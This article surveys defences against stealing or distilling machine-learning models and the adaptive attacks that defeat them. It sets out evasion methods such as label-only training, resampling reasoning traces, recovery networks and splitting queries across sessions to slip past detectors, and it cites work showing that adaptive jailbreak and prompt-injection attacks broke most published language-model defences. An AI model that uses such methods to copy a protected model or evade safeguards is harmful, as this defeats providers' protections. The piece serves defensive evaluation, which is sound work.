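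The victim was a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the copy was Qwen2.5-0.5B. Javaheri and colleagues set ADS to three strengths, which reduced the victim's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. Immediately after training on the victim's answers, the copies trained on altered answers were worse than the copy trained on unaltered ones. After reinforcement learning, the copies from the two lower strengths had nearly caught up with it. They were also better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so training on the altered answers had still helped.

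Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and a victim that has lost 86% of its accuracy is useless to honest users. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a real service. But both models are very small, and some Qwen models are known to improve under reinforcement learning for reasons that don't carry over to other families. The same test with a larger copy from another family would be more convincing.

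Savani, Hartman and others later published TraceGuard, in April 2026, before the re-test by Libon and colleagues. TraceGuard examines whether an attacker can recognise that the traces have been altered, which matters because an attacker who doesn't notice has no reason to clean them. Its evaluation still assumes one call per prompt.

Less conspicuous changes may also be harder to remove. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) presents a defence that changes the style of the traces and tests it against DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model that replaces words and reorders sentences. On GSM8K, the copy trained on the paraphrased traces remained weak. But DIPPER leaves the structure of an argument mostly intact, so an attacker might still succeed by using a strong language model to rewrite each trace from scratch.

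### ADS-C: carrying the method to classifiers

Ullah and Khojasteh adapted ADS to image classifiers in July 2026. The formula stays the same, with classes in place of tokens, but the API returns the whole list of altered probabilities instead of one token sampled from them. The attacker therefore receives the complete perturbation with every query. The direct transfer worked badly, although one would expect the fuller output to make ADS more powerful.

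Good classifiers usually give their top class a very high probability. On CIFAR-10, the victim's median top-class probability was above 99.999%. A small λ therefore changes almost nothing, and below about 0.2 neither the victim nor the copy lost more than a point or two. A larger λ starts to change the top class on the images where the victim is least certain. At λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-100, the copy lost 5.9 points and the victim lost 12.2, so the defence harmed the provider about twice as much as the attacker.

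ADS-C sets the strength separately for each image. For any rival class j, the top class t stays ahead as long as

λ < ln(p_t / p_j) / (Δ̂_j − Δ̂_t)

for every rival with a higher Δ̂ than the top class. Take the bird with probabilities of 0.7 for sparrow, 0.2 for wren and 0.1 for finch, and let Δ̂ be −0.5, 0 and 1. Wren would overtake sparrow at λ = 2.5 and finch at λ = 1.3, so the provider has to stay below 1.3. At λ = 1.2, it returns (0.42, 0.22, 0.36). A picture about which the victim is more certain can take a much larger λ.

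The defended model keeps exactly its original accuracy because its top class never changes. A copy trained on the returned probabilities lost 17.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, 29.6 on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. To reduce the copy's accuracy by the same amounts, unmodified ADS would have lowered the defended model's own accuracy by 27.5, 32.9 and 22.2 points.

The guarantee leaves ADS-C open to label-only training, the attack that defeated reverse sigmoid and MAD-argmax. Ullah and Khojasteh tested this attack and confirmed that it works as well against ADS-C as against an undefended API. They present this as a success because the copy trained on the altered probabilities was 17.1 and 29.7 points worse than the one trained on labels, apparently on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 respectively. But the same result means that an attacker has no reason to use the probabilities.

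By the same figures, the defence barely hinders an attacker who adapts. If training on the probabilities makes the copy lose 17.4 points and training on labels regains 17.1, the attacker ends up only 0.3 points below a copy of the undefended model. On CIFAR-10 there is no loss. The attacker in these tests had pictures from the same source as the victim's training data, which makes labels especially useful.

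Ullah and Khojasteh rely on the hidden surrogate to stop recovery attacks such as D-DAE. MAD also uses a surrogate, but D-DAE still improved the attacker's copy of the model when the attacker could reproduce the defence.

Ullah and Khojasteh also tried relaxing the guarantee to counter label-only training. In one version the API respects the limit on λ only some of the time, and in the other it always applies a minimum strength. Both make some labels wrong, for honest users as well as attackers. The researchers measured each version against whichever worked better for the attacker, labels or probabilities. The first version also brings back the weakness of fresh noise if the API decides anew for each call whether to respect the limit.

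## What an adaptive evaluation should show before a defence is trusted

Researchers have tested the six kinds of defence against very different attackers. For each defence, the table lists the attacker responses its designers tested, those other researchers tested, and how much protection remained against the more successful ones. "Points" means percentage points of the copy's accuracy.

| Defence | Same answer to a repeated query? | Tested by its designers | Tested by others | Protection left |
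|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | No single design | Voting and noise-tolerant learning (Chandrasekaran and colleagues), ordinary training (Wang and colleagues) | About 40 times as many queries for a linear classifier with 40% wrong answers |
| MAD | Yes | Labels only, repeats, crops and flips, other architectures, other optimisers | Partly covered pictures and self-distillation (*Black-Box Dissector*) | About 1 point on CIFAR-10 |
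| Reverse sigmoid and MAD-argmax | Yes | Labels only, and for reverse sigmoid a small recovery network | Larger recovery attacks (Tang and colleagues) | Little on CIFAR-10, about 10 points on birds |
| GRAD² | Yes, while the surrogate stays fixed | Labels only, one other architecture | Other architectures, without adaptation (*Efficient Defense*) | Unknown against recovery attacks and other optimisers |
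| ModelGuard-S | Yes | Labels only, smoothing, three recovery attacks | – | About 16 points on birds, about 2 on CIFAR-10 |
| ADS | No, but every sample has the same tilt | None | Cleaning, resampling and prefill (Libon and colleagues), reweighting (Allouah and colleagues), reinforcement learning (Javaheri and colleagues) | About 5 points on GSM8K after reweighting, almost none at weak settings after resampling |

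In all six cases, an attack suited to the defence produced a better copy than simple training on the altered answers, at least at some settings. The successful attacks often required few extra resources. Label-only training and deleting repeated words from a reasoning trace both take no extra queries.

Which attack works depends on the defence. Averaging repeated responses weakens noise that is redrawn for each query but has no effect on MAD. Keeping only the labels completely removes the effect of reverse sigmoid but leaves MAD's wrong labels in place. An attacker who receives only text has no probabilities to discard and gains more by choosing among several samples. A standard list of attacks is therefore a poor test, since a defence can pass most of it just because the attacks don't apply.

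A defence that preserves the labels looks weak on CIFAR-10 but can look strong on bird classification, so an evaluation should include both kinds of task. It should also compare the defence with an API that returns only the label, which might protect the bird classifier just as well.

### The precedent from other defences

Defences against other attacks on machine learning have failed in this way for years. Much of the early work concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on making the gradients useless to an attacker, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

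Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) followed with a guide to testing such defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, so a section on adaptive attacks in a paper is not enough to show that its defence works.

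The most recent of these studies, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 language model defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or follow an outsider's instructions. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Libon and colleagues cite all four papers and work on the changes artists make to their pictures to stop AI models from learning their style. These changes are the closest parallel to output perturbation, since both methods try to make data harmful to train on, and in both cases the attacker can process the data before training.

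Model stealing is harder to test than adversarial examples, partly because a researcher can check in seconds whether a changed picture fools a classifier, while every attack on an output perturbation ends with training a new copy of the model. If the copy performs badly, the defence may be good or the training may have been poor. Many of the requirements for an evaluation help distinguish these two explanations.

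### Attacks that fit the defence, with controls

An evaluation should give the attacker the full published description of the defence, including its formula and perturbation budget. It should withhold only what a provider can keep secret in practice, such as a random key or the surrogate's weights. The MAD paper, for example, never tests the attack that follows from the defence's own formula.

Each attack also needs a control, in which it faces a defence already known to be weak. A simple measure of success is the share of the lost accuracy that the attack wins back:

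R = (adaptive copy − unadapted copy) / (undefended copy − unadapted copy)

Suppose a copy of an undefended model reaches 75%, random noise lowers this to 60%, and averaging repeated answers brings it back to 72%. The attack has recovered 12 of the 15 lost percentage points, so R is 80% and the attack works. If the same attack gets an R of zero against a new defence, the failure is due to the defence and not to a faulty attack. The repeated-query test of MAD had no such control.

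A second control is to apply the attack to an undefended model, to check whether any gain comes from undoing the defence. Libon and colleagues did this for resampling. The rotation task that Tang and colleagues added to the copy's training failed this control because it lowered accuracy even without a defence.

### Counting queries and combining attacks

Evaluators should state the query budget (calls) and the data budget (prompts) separately. Retrying wrong answers helped the attacker against ADS only when the attacker could make more calls than it had prompts, and researchers who vary only the size of the transfer set would miss this effect.

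Libon and colleagues recommend basing the attacker's budget on what the attacker could afford compared with the next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch. Most papers use the size of the benchmark instead. Libon and colleagues also recommend stating which API features each claim assumes, and they want providers to repeat the evaluation when those features change. The effect on ADS of prefilling one word supports this advice.

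Attackers can combine several responses to a defence, but evaluations rarely test combinations. The tests of MAD, for example, left out label-only training combined with crops. Six possible responses give 63 combinations, which is too many copies to train at every strength of a defence. An evaluator can instead start with the best single response and keep adding whichever remaining response helps most, until none helps. This requires training at most 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 copies for each strength.

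A step that an attacker adds to get around a defence can also make the copied model worse. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* reports that translating watermarked answers into French and back before training lowered the copies' accuracy by 5 to 11 points. Paraphrasing the answers lowered it by 0.1 to 3.6 points. An attacker who noticed this on a few test questions would leave the rewriting out, and the evaluator should do the same.

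### Training the copies

The evaluator should retune the copy's training for every attack and every strength of the defence. Otherwise a copy may look weak because its settings were chosen for clean answers. MAD's designers switched the optimiser to Adam and Adagrad but described no search for a suitable learning rate. In the *Black-Box Dissector* experiments, doubling the weight decay recovered most of the accuracy lost by removing self-distillation, so a single setting can matter almost as much as a component of the attack. The copy trained without the defence needs the same tuning, or the comparison will favour the attacker.

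A real attacker can tune only on data they have. A few hundred hand-labelled pictures or a set of mathematics problems with known answers would be a reasonable allowance. The final accuracy should be measured on test data that was not used for tuning.

The copies should also differ in architecture and optimiser. The GRAD² paper tests one other architecture and no other optimiser. Architecture and optimiser both matter more for GRAD², which is meant to steer gradients, than for a defence that only supplies false targets.

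Repeated training runs show how much of a difference is chance. If the accuracy of a copy varies between runs with standard deviation s, and the evaluator trains k copies under each of two conditions, the standard error of the difference is

s√(2/k)

Allouah and colleagues reported one average over three runs with a standard error of almost three points, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about five points. With that much variation, an evaluator would need about eight runs per condition for a true difference of five points to be two standard errors from zero. With only one run of each, an evaluator could easily rank two defences in the wrong order.

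### Reporting the result

An attacker chooses the attack, so the trade-off curve should show the most accurate copy that any attack produced at each level of utility. Averaging over attacks, or plotting a separate curve for each, can hide which defence does better against the strongest attack on it. On the bird classifier, copies made with an unadapted attack reached 32.1% accuracy against ModelGuard-W and 53.0% against ModelGuard-S, which makes ModelGuard-W look 21 points better. With the best reported attack on each defence, the copies reached 67.7% and 55.6%, so ModelGuard-S is 12 points better.

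A report can easily misidentify the strongest attack, as *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) does. Its defence, Knowledge Trap, lowered the copy's agreement with a victim on medical questions by 8.2 points. Splitting the queries over 20 sessions reduced this loss to 1.1 points, with an uncertainty of 1.4, and the curve should show this result. The paper instead describes filtering out irrelevant answers as the strongest of the evasions it tried. The strictest version of this filter left the copy 15.8 points below an undefended one, so an attacker would have done better without the filter.

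The report should also give the accuracy of a model trained without the victim's answers, but with the same pretrained network, correctly labelled examples and computing time as the attacker's copy. The attacker can reach this accuracy without querying the victim, so no defence can push a sensible attacker below it. Libon and colleagues point out that an attacker would not use ADS traces that make the copy worse than it was at the start.

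With this baseline, an evaluator can calculate how much of the benefit of stealing remains. Suppose the starting model solves 40% of the problems, a copy trained on clean answers solves 57%, and the best copy trained on altered answers solves 52%. The defence lowers the copy's accuracy by only 5 points out of 57, but it removes 5 of the 17 points gained by stealing, or 29%. Which figure matters depends on whether the provider wants to prevent a competent rival or only to make its answers less valuable.

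### When raising the cost is enough

Some researchers think it is unreasonable to require a defence to hold against the best attack, and consider it useful if it makes copying more expensive. Dai and Dong regard the query budget as the attacker's main constraint, and Knowledge Trap is designed to waste it. When a user's queries look like an attempt at extraction, the API adds references to obscure topics, such as obsolete medical theories, to its answers. The information is correct but almost useless for training, and an automated attacker that asks follow-up questions about every new term will use its queries on these topics.

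A defence that forces an attacker to make more queries can also make other defences more effective. If a provider bans accounts after a set number of suspicious queries, an attacker who needs ten times as many queries also needs about ten times as many accounts, and each new account gives the provider another chance to notice the attack.

The way to test this argument is to measure the cost. Let N(a) be the number of queries an attacker needs to produce a copy with accuracy a. The cost factor of a defence is

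F(a) = N(a) with the defence / N(a) without it

To estimate how many more queries an attacker needs because of the defence, the evaluator trains copies at several query budgets with and without it, using the best attack each time, and compares the budgets needed to reach the same accuracy. If no copy trained against the defence reaches that accuracy, the report should say so and give the largest budget tried. Several published results allow at least a rough estimate.

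| Defence and task | Target for the copy | Queries without | Queries with | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% wrong answers, linear classifier | Very high precision | 900 | 36,546 | 41 |
| Labels only, CIFAR-10 | 78% agreement with the victim | 4,800 | 19,200 | 4 |
| Labels only, MNIST | 96 to 97% agreement | 300 | 19,200 | About 64 |
| ADS at its three weakest settings, GSM8K | Near-complete recovery | 5,231 | About 10,500 | About 2 |
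| Knowledge Trap, medical questions | 62.3% agreement | 500 | More than 1,000 | More than 2 |

The Knowledge Trap figure is a lower limit because the defended copy had reached only 57.2% after 1,000 queries. It also assumes an attacker who does not try to evade the defence. When the queries were split over 20 sessions, the two copies were about equally good at 500 queries, so the factor was probably close to 1.

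Even a large proportional increase can leave the total cost small. The 41-fold increase in the first row raised the price of the linear classifier from $0.09 to $3.65. A company that would otherwise spend millions training a model may accept even a 64-fold increase if the starting price is low enough. The need for more distinct inputs can be a more serious obstacle, since an attacker can't always buy 64 times as many suitable medical scans.

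The same defence also raises costs for users and the provider. The matched-utility results for ADS suggest that, at the higher strengths in the main range, the attacker's cost factor was hardly larger than an honest user's. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, generating answers on GSM8K took 2.9 times as long with ADS. A defence that raises costs is worth having when the attacker's factor is clearly larger than the users' and the provider's, and ADS doesn't seem to meet that condition.

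Libon and colleagues also object that a provider that believes its model is safe may put less effort into better protection, and that policymakers may write rules that rely on a defence that doesn't work. They conclude that an overstated defence can be worse than none. This objection applies more to overstating the benefit than to modest defences, since a provider that published a cost factor of 2 would not mislead anyone.

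### The October 2026 benchmark

Results are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own models and data. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) addressed this in March by running nine versions of output-level defences through one pipeline, with a 14-billion-parameter victim and a 7-billion-parameter copy. But the attacker sent each prompt only once and trained on the answers without processing them. According to Libon and colleagues, Jiang acknowledges that stronger attackers could make the defences less effective.

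*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026) also varied the attack. It covers six extraction attacks and ten defences, but only three of the defences, ADS, DOGe and Trace Rewriting, try to spoil training. DOGe retrains the last layer of a model so that its answers are worse to learn from, and Trace Rewriting has a language model rewrite each answer before release. The other seven defences try to detect suspicious queries or to prove later that a model is a copy.

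The researchers tested the three training defences against three of the six attacks. SeqKD trains directly on the victim's answers. QEDKS does too, but it generates its own queries and follow-up questions. SODA trains the copy to prefer the victim's answers to its own. Each attacker had 1,000 queries, the victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the copy started from Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the copy's average accuracy over six standard tests.

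| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

QEDKS lost 3.5 points under ADS, and the other eight changes were about a point or less. Two of the copies were slightly better with a defence than without. The researchers conclude that a defence's effect depends on the attack, and suggest that each attack uses the altered answers differently.

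Chance could explain most of the small differences. The limited number of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of up to half a point. Comparing copies on the same questions reduces this error, but variation between training runs adds to it, and the researchers used only one fixed seed.

QEDKS also had a learning rate ten times as high as SeqKD's and made four times as many updates for the same number of queries, so its copy may have changed more whether or not the defence altered the answers. The researchers deliberately used each attack's own settings, but they didn't tune the small trainable adapters separately for each method.

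The benchmark also lacks a copy trained without the victim's answers, and its other results suggest that some of the attacks had stolen very little. The researchers asked several models 508 multiple-choice questions and counted how often each gave the victim's answer. The untouched Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the victim on 27.8%, the SeqKD copy on 25.2% and the SODA copy on 25.4%. Only the QEDKS copy had moved clearly towards the victim, with 46.7%. ADS may have had a visible effect on QEDKS alone because the other attacks had gained too little for a defence to remove.

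Results from undefended Llama models also suggest that these tests measure little of what the copy learned from the victim. With SeqKD, the copy's accuracy was 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. Five of the six tests are multiple-choice, and 80% of the queries came from general user requests. ADS was designed to spoil long reasoning traces, so a benchmark with more mathematics and code would be a fairer test of it.

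The researchers tested each defence at only one strength and measured the effect on the copies, so their results don't form a trade-off curve. They applied the paraphrasing and translation attacks only to watermarked answers. The benchmark shows that a result against one attack may not carry over to another, but it doesn't establish how well the three defences would do against an attacker who adapts.

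Two of the three detectors flagged every batch of QEDKS queries and almost none of the SeqKD batches. QEDKS, the one attack that ADS clearly hindered, was therefore also the easiest to detect. The false-alarm rates are less certain, because the researchers measured them on only four batches of ordinary queries.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

The two largest claims of success against distillation come from companies and concern hidden reasoning. Many providers show users only the final answer and a summary of the model's reasoning, and attackers try to get the full text. A defence against this refuses or blocks access without altering the answers users receive, so its results are not evidence that output perturbation works.

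OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports an internal test with automated attackers that adapted to the defences. When the attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer, their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* notes that the results combine six attacker models.

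OpenAI deserves credit for testing against adaptive attackers, which most designers of output perturbations did not do. But the headline fall in the success rate, from 54.0% to 0.2%, overstates the improvement against an attacker who can choose the easier target. That attacker's success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.9%. If these are success rates per attempt and the attempts are independent, the average number of attempts needed rises from about 2 to about 111, a factor of 60. The headline figures would give a factor of 270.

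The rates are also averages over six attackers, and the best of the six presumably did better than the average. OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change mattered. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested also had reported rates near zero at first, which is another reason for caution. An outside team with time to study the new safeguards might find weaknesses that the automated attackers missed.

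Anthropic measured real traffic instead. On 12 October 2026, it said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens from Claude than before, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company also reported a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which normally means that the system wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests.

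The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and bans, usage caps and charges for persistent offenders. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue as a result.

Measuring real traffic avoids an unrealistic test, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some attackers have learned to look like ordinary customers, the count falls even though they are still copying the model. Some may also have moved to another provider, which would be a success for Anthropic but not for the industry.

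Extracting fewer tokens also doesn't make a copy proportionally worse. When Oliynyk and colleagues cut the number of labels for a CIFAR-10 copy from 45,000 to 1,000, its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 81.6%. The relationship may be quite different for reasoning traces. In February, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with suspected distillers. If a campaign of that size shrank by a factor of 10 to 100, between 160,000 and 1.6 million exchanges would remain, many more than the 5,231 prompts in the ADS experiments.

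In an internal OpenAI study reported by Asianet Newsable, copies trained on the exact reasoning traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests than copies trained on what users normally see, which is the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions. The copies trained on the full traces kept an advantage after further reinforcement learning. Even if a defence hid the reasoning perfectly, attackers would still have the visible material, and output perturbation would have to protect that.
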